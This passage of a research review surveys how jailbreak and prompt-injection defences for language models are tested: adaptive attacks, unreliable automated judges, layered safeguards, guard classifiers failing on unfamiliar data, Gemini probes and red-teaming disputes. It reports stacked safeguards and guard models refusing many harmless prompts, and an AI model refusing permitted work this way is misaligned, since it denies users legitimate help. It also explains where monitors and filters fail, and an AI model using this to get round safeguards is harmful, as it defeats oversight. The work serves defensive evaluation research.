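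Some of that rise may come from more tries. If each message had a 1% chance of success, 15 independent messages would succeed at least once in 14% of cases. For anyone deciding whether to use an agent, the final success rate matters more than its cause, because a real attacker can both adapt the attack and try repeatedly.

The choice of attacker also mattered, since three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

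*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Stock disguises, such as putting the request into code, worked in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An adaptive search that grew a tree of rewritten prompts got harmful answers to 8.5% of the requests from Opus 4.8 and 5.0% from Fable 5.

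These percentages are not quite comparable, because Franco tried six disguises on each request and counted every try separately. But even if each success was on a different request, the disguises worked on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, so the adaptive attack was at least eight times as successful.

Some designers of defences now run adaptive tests themselves. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) first retested earlier defences. On a small model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40, so the choice of cases may explain part of the gap.

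They then tried training a model on attacks from an adaptive attacker, but this failed. The attacker found two templates that worked and kept producing variations on them, since searching only for success does little to encourage variety. After training on these, the model did worse against one unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

He and colleagues therefore rewarded the attacker for using new strategies as well. They also trained the defended agent to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, rather than whether the data looks like an attack, because an attacker can reword the data but can't change the request. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the resulting defence, RETA. That is a much better test than most of the twelve earlier defences had when they were published, but the designers still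 ran it themselves with a chosen set of attacks, and outsiders have often overturned such results for image defences.

### Why language models are harder to test than image classifiers

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the tests are poor partly because attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

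An attack on an image is fairly easy to define, because the label has to be wrong and the change has to stay within a limit. Jailbreaks have no natural limit on the change, because the answer is forbidden whatever the prompt was. Attackers can write anything, and those with a copy of the model can also retrain it. But not every prompt that produces harmful text is a meaningful attack. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage they have just typed learns nothing from the answer.

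Without a formal definition of harm, researchers can't prove guarantees like those from randomised smoothing. They also lack the kind of fast, reliable search for attacks that made adversarial training work for images when run inside the training loop. Defenders therefore train on known attacks, add filters, or alter the input at random. Outsiders have trouble checking the results because companies often update their models without saying so.

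Prompt injection fits this account less well. Rando and colleagues accept that the attacker's goal is often clear, such as making an agent send an email, and that a program can check whether the agent did so. This makes the AgentDojo results more reliable than most jailbreak figures, although the competition's organisers still needed human judges for some disputed cases.

Rando and colleagues also discuss several opposing views, including that the work has become harder because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. They don't reject this view, but they want each paper to state whether it demonstrates a real danger or studies a narrow problem precisely enough to measure progress. The history of image defences supports both sides, because limiting how much an attacker could change an image let researchers compare defences but didn't make those defences safe from other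 kinds of attack.

Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard even to say what a language model must never answer, because a user can split a forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones. They are responding to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, since a language model only has to avoid certain answers in all circumstances, whereas an image classifier has to recognise every cat.

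### Automated judges

In large jailbreak tests, another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several ways in which such judges go wrong. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. Attackers can fool judges just as they fool other models. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can also get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers.

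Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on more than five million answers. The resulting attack success rates differed between the judges by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

A faulty judge can also exaggerate the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. If it wrongly calls 1% of harmless answers harmful, an attack that gets one try has a 1% chance of a false success, while one that gets 100 tries has a 63% chance of at least one. A search may also end up exploiting the judge's errors. In the tests of StruQ, the attacking model got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence, so the team checked all its attacks by hand.

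Franco had five models from different companies judge each apparent success and required four of them to agree. The strictest judge confirmed 20% of the apparent successes and the most lenient 66.5%. If one vote had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have looked slightly easier to break than Fable 5.1, at 10.4% against 9.9%. With four votes required, Fable 5.1 looked easier to break, at 8.2% against 5.8% for Opus 4.8.

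Automated judges also miss successful attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), one author labelled 618 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and found 494 harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. The judge had contradicted itself or refused to give a verdict on most of this sample, so its error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

Beyer and colleagues say in defence of automated judges that nothing else is practical at this scale and that the judges keep improving. This is reasonable when the difference being measured is as large as the one Franco found between stock disguises and adaptive search, but less convincing when models differ by only two or three percentage points.

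### Are newer models harder to break?

AI companies often say that their newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true in general, but they see improvement mainly against typical attacks rather than the worst ones. In the hijacking test, for example, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks succeeded 81% of the time.

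In Franco's study, the newest of the three models did worst. The two kinds of attack that all three faced succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came mostly from one-shot persuasion, in which the attacker gives a plausible reason for the request and doesn't adapt to the reply. It worked on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

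Fable 5's lead under tree search was also partly due to it answering fewer prompts. It gave some answer to 56% of them, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Among the prompts each model answered, tree search succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Whether declining to answer counts as robustness depends on how many harmless questions the model also declines, which these tests did not measure.

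A public competition also found large differences. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They broke every model at least once, but a single success means little when each model faced more than 19,000 attempts on average. The number of successes is more useful. It differed sharply between models and did not consistently fall as models became more capable. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. A company choosing a model for an agent therefore has good reason to compare test results and not just buy the latest model.

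### Do layers fail independently?

Companies often put several safeguards around a model in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two layers see the same attacks, and let $a$ be the share that gets past the first layer and $b$ the share that gets past the second. The share that gets past both is

$$ab + r\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and they fail independently, $r$ is zero and 1% of attacks get past both. If $r$ is 0.5, 5.5% do.

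Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure this for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. They first attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests and checked whether the same requests got through. The correlations between pairs of safeguards ran from 0.49 to 0.65, leaving out the guard classifier, which blocked nearly everything. When they ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards, the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests were easier to get answered, and this explained most of the correlation between safeguards, so that correlation is not strong evidence of a shared weakness.

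The correlation therefore shows neither that any two of these safeguards share a particular flaw nor that they fail independently. A test of the whole stack was more informative. Based on the separate tests, 47% of requests should have got past all six safeguards other than the guard classifier, but 57% did when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together. The strongest of the six let through 65% on its own, so combining them helped, but less than expected.

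A company that ran only the first attack would have thought the guard classifier far stronger than it was. Alone, the classifier let through 3% of those attacks, and all seven layers together let through 2%. The difference was too small to mean much, so the other layers seemed unnecessary. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which a language model rewrote the request after reading the replies. It tested only about a thirtieth as many prompts, but 19% of its attacks got past the guard classifier.

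The stack also led to refusals of many harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them led to a refusal for 60% of a set of harmless prompts. Used together, they led to refusals for 83%. Some of the safeguards change the model's input, and combining them caused refusals that none of them caused alone.

The study used two older models of about seven billion parameters and did not cover prompt injection or longer conversations. Its percentages may not apply to a commercial system, but the advice to attack the whole stack should, because the reason for it does not depend on model size.

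Rando and colleagues accept that layers of defence have clearly protected users. They worry that outsiders will find a complicated, secret system hard to test, so a company may lose some understanding of its security even as it reduces the number of failures.

### How realistic is the attacker?

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power, because it tests whether a defence works at all, not how many resources an attack takes. Many real attackers are less persistent, and the paper agrees that filters can stop unskilled ones. PIGuard reduced the ready-made attack's success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. With PromptGuard, the agent completed almost as many tasks as before, but the ready-made attack still worked 26% of the time.

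Successful searches on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a median of 13 to 46 queries to reach their first success, depending on the defence. That is far fewer than the 256,000 runs that GCG can take, though the medians exclude searches that failed.

A better objection is that when the team attacked a filter, the search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, while someone who hides instructions on a web page normally gets neither. He may be able to practise first, however, by downloading a public filter or opening an account with the same product. His practice system need not match the target exactly, since the attacks from the hijacking test also worked in environments they were not designed for. Practising might attract the company's attention, and these tests did not include that risk.

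Some defences do not depend on how long an attacker searches. CaMeL, for example, has the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside data, so instructions hidden in the data cannot add a new step to the plan. The team left such defences out because its attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. These defences suit only some jobs. An agent can plan ahead if the user asks it to send a certain file to a certain colleague, but not if the user asks it to read an email and do whatever the sender needs.

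## Guard classifiers on unfamiliar attack data, 2025–2026

Guard classifiers can also fail when nobody has adapted an attack to them. Developers mostly train them on public collections of prompts, but customers' prompts may look quite different. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Several recent studies have simulated one by keeping part of the data out of training, as Lincoln Laboratory did with its new intrusions. Some found that classifiers caught nearly all attacks and others that they missed most of them, largely because the studies kept out different parts of the data.

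### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, instructions hidden in emails, and ordinary office mail. Fomin's main classifier was a probe on the activations of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, similar to the probe Anthropic used for its first check.

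In cross-validation, every dataset appears in both the training and the test data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains a classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

Fomin compared the two methods using the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of attacks a classifier catches against the share of harmless prompts it flags, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

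The classifier's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets it had never seen. So when given one attack and one benign input, it scored the benign input as the likelier attack in four of 1,000 pairs in cross-validation and 88 of 1,000 on the unseen datasets. With probes on three other language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Six of the datasets had official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar dataset with accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset.

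| Dataset | Accuracy after training on the same dataset | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

(The two columns use different samples of each dataset.)

The size of the drop is hard to predict. InjecAgent is a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of an AI agent's tools. Without training on this dataset, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in it, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

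Part of the fall in AUC may come from the way Fomin calculated it. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the tests. Each dataset's scores came from a differently trained classifier, and if one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each separates attacks from harmless prompts well. Accuracy has a similar problem because it depends on a threshold, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. But a company faces the threshold problem too, since it has to choose one before it knows what its users will send.

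### Recognising the source instead of the attack

A classifier can do well in cross-validation without learning what an attack looks like. Every prompt in the Enron collection is a harmless company email, so recognising the style of those emails is enough to label them correctly. Fomin tested how easy this is by training a second classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for random guessing.

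Fomin then looked for features that the attack classifier might be using as shortcuts. This required a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a much longer list, mostly zeros, whose entries are easier to interpret. One entry might respond to role-play and another to email headers. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$. The feature's retention is

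$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature that responds to email headers has a weight of −2, so it counts as evidence that a prompt is harmless. Without the Enron dataset its weight is −0.3, and without any other single dataset it stays near −2. Its retention is 0.15, because most of its weight came from Enron. A retention near 1 means the feature does not depend on any one dataset, and a negative retention means it would count as evidence for the opposite answer without one of the datasets.

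Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts. A cut-off of 0.3 would give seven, and 0.7 would give 28. The formula also can't distinguish a shortcut from a genuine sign of attack that occurs in only one dataset.

When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features could take their place. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between the two tests.

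Seven fixes also failed to close the gap. Fomin's attempts included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the kinds of attack, and training the classifier against an opposing model trained to identify the dataset. The effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

Deleting the 16 directions in the model's internal numbers that best identified the dataset caused the largest loss, a 34.4-point drop in accuracy on InjecAgent, though it raised accuracy on LLMail, a collection of attacks in emails, by 21.4 points. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. For example, signs that a text came from an agent's tool might reveal its dataset and also help the classifier notice that an instruction is out of place there.

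### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Fomin could choose what the classifiers trained on. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) instead tested ten finished guard models, including ones from Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspected that developers had trained their models on the public prompts (contamination), but acknowledged that the test could not prove it.

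Harmless prompts also made up a much larger share of the public set (about 500 of 1,300) than of the new one (ten of 145). A model that let everything through would classify 38% of the public set correctly and 7% of the new one. It would seem to have become more than 30 points worse on unfamiliar attacks, although it caught no attacks in either set.

Young's totals allow an estimate of how many of the harmful prompts each model caught. The estimates below are ranges because a model may have classified anywhere from none to all of the ten harmless new prompts correctly.

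| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about equally few harmful prompts in both sets, so nearly all of its apparent drop comes from the mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop is real and far exceeds the margin of error, which is about eight points with only 145 prompts.

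But the new prompts were also a different kind of attack. Many of the public prompts ask outright for something harmful, while more than half of the new ones present the request as research or business. For example, a supposed supplier asks how to get into a company's vendor database. On average, the ten models misclassified 96.8% of the business prompts.

Error rates also varied greatly by kind of attack within the public data. They were between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard test collection, and 57% on jailbreaks that people posted online in 2022 and 2023. Young also chose styles of attack that seemed likely to work, and a developer might reasonably disagree that a guard model should block a question about a vendor database. Testing newly written prompts in the blunt style of the public ones would help separate these explanations. If Qwen3Guard caught those prompts,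 contamination would be an unlikely reason for its drop.

Young recommends choosing guard models mainly by how little their scores drop on new prompts. But a small drop is useful only if the model does well on both familiar and new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points, yet it was right only about half the time on either set and wrongly blocked 25.7% of harmless prompts. Blocking too readily is an advantage on a set where 93% of the prompts are harmful. In 11.1% of cases, the model also answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes with the content it was supposed to block.

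### Attack families caught almost perfectly

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AdvGuard, which looks for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions over a series of messages. It links messages with similar meanings and classifies the pattern of links. The researchers trained it on three families of extraction attack at a time and tested it on the fourth. On average, it caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks, with no false alarms.

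All four families try to extract the same kind of hidden text, often by sending one variation after another, so their patterns of links may be similar even when their wording differs. People also return to the same subject in harmless conversations, where AdvGuard's false alarm rate reached 3.4%.

*AttentionSwitch*, from November 2026, is a similar case, although it changes how a language model processes a prompt instead of adding a guard classifier. Obidov, Yu and colleagues trained it on 120 examples for each of five models. The models then refused 99.05% of harmful prompts from nine kinds of attack, up from about 71% without the defence. Six of the nine kinds were not used in training.

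The training attacks included GCG. Like GCG, five of the six unfamiliar attacks use gradients to search for text, and one of those five is GCG run on several requests and models at once. With only 30 training examples, the refusal rate was 96.58% against the nine fixed attacks and 85.23% against two attacks that adapted to the defence, though the examples in the two tests differed slightly.

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) left one type of jailbreak at a time out of a classifier's training data. The classifier caught between 92% and 100% of the omitted type. Training on similar attacks may have helped. Three of the five types claim some special power or permission for the model, so leaving out one of them still left the other two in the training data, and the classifier caught at least 96% of the omitted type.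 It did worst on appeals to ethics, which the researchers consider the most distinct type.

Even 92% may be too optimistic. Another classifier, with an accuracy somewhere above 80%, had sorted most of the jailbreaks into types, so some examples of each left-out type were probably mislabeled and stayed in the training data.

Adding a few examples of unfamiliar attacks to the training data can greatly improve a classifier's accuracy. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a classifier on prompts built from templates. It scored 100% on a random split, where 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Akhi then left three types of attack out of the training data: encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, on a test where calling every prompt malicious would score 66.0%. The classifier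 caught only 18.2% of the encoded and otherwise disguised attacks. When Akhi added 24 examples of disguised and split attacks to the training data, accuracy on part of the test rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither more training data of the old types nor a larger model helped nearly as much.

Fomin's results show more directly how much it helps to train on a similar dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when one of the two datasets at a time was left out of training, but only 44.6% when both were. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in other text, leaving out the whole category lowered the rate by only about one point more than leaving out a single dataset. Similar training data therefore helps much more in some categories than in others, and a tester has to measure the effect.

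A near-perfect result on a left-out attack family is therefore most convincing when the tester has also left out closely related families. It also helps to show that a simpler classifier fails the same test, or to compare the result with that of a classifier trained on the left-out family, as UAR does for images.

The choice of dataset can matter as much as the choice of family. A detector from the security company ProtectAI caught 78.9% of hidden instructions in Akhi's test but 8% in Fomin's. Fomin had to convert whole conversations to plain text for the detector, which may have made detection harder, but a customer with similar data might have to do the same.

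### False alarms on real traffic

AUC, also abbreviated AUROC, covers every possible threshold, whereas a guard classifier in use normally has one. Developers often set it by running the classifier on harmless prompts and choosing the score that only a small share, such as 5%, exceed. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether that share stays at 5% with real users. The study examined four detectors that use a language model's internal signals, on four language models and twelve families of published jailbreaks.

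With thresholds set on Dolly, a tidy collection of instructions, a detector called MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. That is 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate. Each threshold was based on only 200 prompts, but chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Thresholds set on equally few prompts from real users produced fewer false alarms, so the main problem was the kind of prompt used to set them.

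Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but MTK then missed some attack families almost entirely. On Llama-3, the AUC for one family was 0.918, yet MTK caught only 0.2% of its attacks. This is possible because AUC measures how often an attack scores higher than a harmless prompt, and an attack can outscore most harmless prompts while staying under the threshold. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches none of the attacks. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the same family when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%.

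Even a 5% false-positive rate is high for a popular chatbot, because most alarms will be false if attacks are rare, as Axelsson calculated for intrusion detectors. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any of the language models. The highest average AUC was 0.962.

Adding examples of a missed attack can help a detector catch it, but may weaken detection of other attacks. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful ones with examples resembling an attack family that MTK had missed. On Llama-3, this raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of that family and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.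 A developer who retested only the missed family might not notice the losses on the others.

Testers can combine a fixed threshold with leave-one-dataset-out testing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of released prompt-injection detectors, describes an evaluation called Gate AI that sets one threshold with a low false alarm rate and checks how well that threshold carries over to each dataset left out of training.

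### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Harmless security questions can look very similar to these requests, and harmless prompts are far more common. When choosing thresholds, the researchers therefore weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They weighted false alarms on harmless security questions less heavily than missed attacks, because they considered occasional mistakes on those questions acceptable.

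They also made every test set differ from the training and validation data. The hardest change was length. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on artificial ones that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request surrounded by code.

A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt will almost certainly miss such a request, because a 90-token request contributes only one part in 10,000 to the average. Using the highest single-token score avoids this, but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to set off an alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false high score, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would set off an alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of a million tokens 63% of the time.

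The researchers' preferred probe calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest.

| Classifier | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Average weighted towards important tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Highest scores from single tokens | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
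| Highest ten-token average (preferred) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The weighted error depends heavily on how much weight false alarms are given. The second probe missed nearly nine out of ten long attacks and still got a better overall score than the third, which missed almost none. A company more worried about attacks than about annoying its users might rank the third probe higher.

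Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues got similar results with fewer resources by changing how the probe combines its scores. Fomin's repairs had achieved much less, perhaps because Google's researchers knew exactly which change they had to design for.

Probes also cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. The researchers tried letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the estimates were uncertain enough that this ranking could be wrong. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

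The preferred probe still missed about a quarter of attacks that build up over several messages, and 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues called this last test "adaptive red teaming", but the final version rewrote each attack only once, without feedback from the probe. They had first built a more complicated attacker that kept revising its prompts, but dropped it because it did not do significantly better.

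## What red-teaming can establish: the dispute and the official guidance, 2023–2026

Nobody has settled what "adaptive red teaming" must include, so Kramár and colleagues could use the term for a single round of rewriting. Governments began to rely on red-teaming anyway. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned it eight times and told federal agencies to write guidelines for it. Security specialists have since argued about whether AI red-teaming just needs better procedures, or whether no amount of attacking can show that a system is secure.

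### Six exercises with one name

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises that developers or organisers had described publicly. The targets were Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a group of models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Depending on the exercise, the attackers included invited specialists, members of the public, paid crowdworkers or other language models.

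A few exercises had a specific goal, such as finding risks to national security, but most looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Developers hoped a broad goal would lead testers to try many different things, but some testers with limited time kept returning to a subject where harmful answers came easily, so the harder subjects may have gone untested. Specialists had more time, and sometimes had a version of the model without safeguards.

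The developers published examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the six exercises. One developer released all 38,961 attacks. Feffer and colleagues worked from public documents, so the companies may have tested more carefully than they disclosed. The researchers accept that red-teaming may work well in private. They object to presenting it to the public and regulators as the answer to every risk, which they say verges on "security theater".

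The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, heard similar complaints at a workshop in December 2024. Participants from companies, universities and government agreed that there were no established best practices for red-teaming. According to CSET (2025), a company that says "we will red-team this AI model for safety" is promising to measure how safe the model is, but many people hear a promise that it will be safe. CSET would treat red-teaming results as a snapshot of what can happen under particular conditions.

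CSET suggests attacking the same model with and without its safeguards to show how much the safeguards contribute. It also suggests counting how many characters or words an attacker has to change in a prompt to get past each version of a model. That count is easy to compute but probably a poor measure of difficulty, because a three-word change can take a week to find. The query counts in the phishing competition were misleading for the same reason.

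The bluntest criticism came from people who organise red-teaming events. *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* (DEF CON Franklin, 2025), a joint publication of the conference and the University of Chicago, includes a chapter titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Its main contributor, Sven Cattell, runs AI Village, the part of DEF CON devoted to AI. At the 2023 event, participants had looked for single examples of bad behaviour by models. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* conceded that such examples can show where to look but are not a proper evaluation of a model.

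In 2024 the organisers therefore asked for evidence that a flaw was more than a one-off. Nearly 500 people took part, and 48 of them shared $7,850 in bounties. The top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

Cattell mainly argues that testers can't tell whether a model is misbehaving unless its developer has said what the model is for. Developers publish "model cards" meant to explain this, but Cattell finds most of them inadequate. He wants developers to start from the uses they intend and the restrictions they want. Anyone who reports a flaw would then have to describe an attack within that scope and show statistically that it works too easily. Since no test before release can cover every input, he also wants permanent programmes through which outsiders can report flaws. He points to medical devices, for which US law requires only vague "best efforts" before release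 but has detailed rules for handling reports afterwards.

This seems right for flaws that a company can correct before they do much damage. It is less reassuring for a chatbot that might help someone make a weapon, because the first person to find a flaw may not report it.

### Borrowing from the network intruders

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) offer a remedy for much of this in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They argue that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cyber red-teaming, which has had decades to work out its procedures. Feffer and two others who worked on the earlier comparison are among the seven authors, so the paper is better read as a sequel to that comparison than as a reply.

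They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described planning the exercise with the system's owner, scanning the system or analysing its ordinary software for weaknesses. Each group therefore neglected the part of the system that the other knew how to attack.

A cyber red team normally begins by agreeing on rules of engagement with the organisation it will attack. These set out which systems the team may touch, which attacker it will imitate, what it must not do, and when it may publish. They also give the testers legal protection. The team then uses intelligence about real criminals or spies to choose likely methods, and tries the easy ones first. Afterwards it reports what it found and works with the organisation on repairs.

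If a flaw affects other companies too, the team or the owner tells them privately and gives them time to fix it before the details become public. Security specialists call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Sinha and colleagues give an example of what happens without it. Researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

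Sinha and colleagues also think a realistic threat model would change what AI researchers study. In many jailbreak papers, researchers try to extract dangerous information without asking whether an attacker could find it with an ordinary web search. A team that started from the attacker's goal would have to check this first.

Some researchers would rather set up separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI. They argue that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software, and that borrowed rules could impose the wrong structure while the field is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care which part of a system is AI and will take the easiest way in. This is a good reason to test the whole system, and it agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues' findings on phishing. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a procedure that suits the software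 around a model can still be wrong for the model itself.

The clearest difference is in how easily flaws can be repaired. A programmer can often remove an ordinary security bug by changing a few lines of code, but adversarial examples have had no reliable fix for more than a decade. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that ordinary computing also has some unfixable flaws, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. Engineers block the known attacks and add other layers of protection to make new ones harder. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, with longer disclosure periods and designs that stay safe when the model fails.

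Cyber red-teaming offers good habits for planning and reporting a test, but much less guidance on how to interpret a failed attack. MITRE's evaluations carefully imitate real hacking groups but follow a fixed script, and CSET points out that cyber red-teaming, like AI red-teaming, only tries to measure security. Better procedures would make AI tests more realistic and easier to compare, but the absence of a successful attack would still not prove that a system is secure.

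### Security without a meter

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Virginia, thinks the interest in red-teaming is a sign that AI security is immature. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares the field with software security in 1998, when specialists talked mainly about penetration testing and buffer overflows, a common bug in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Most AI security specialists now talk about red-teaming and prompt injection.

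The institute's co-founder, Gary McGraw, was already making this argument at the time. Companies would release a program, hire a "tiger team" to break into it and patch the holes the team found, a practice he called "penetrate and patch". In *Testing for security during development* (1998), McGraw wanted companies to analyse security-critical code while they were writing it, with methods borrowed from safety engineering. He later called penetration testing a "badness-ometer", because it can show that a program is in bad shape but never that it is in good shape. The Hackers' Almanack uses the phrase "penetrate and patch" in its advice on AI.

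According to BIML, software security advanced over the next 30 years because specialists looked beyond a program's external behaviour, first to its source code, then to the design of the whole system, and finally to how companies build software. BIML says a similar move will "probably" work for AI. Meanwhile, it advises companies to clean up the data their models learn from and adopt good processes for managing risk.

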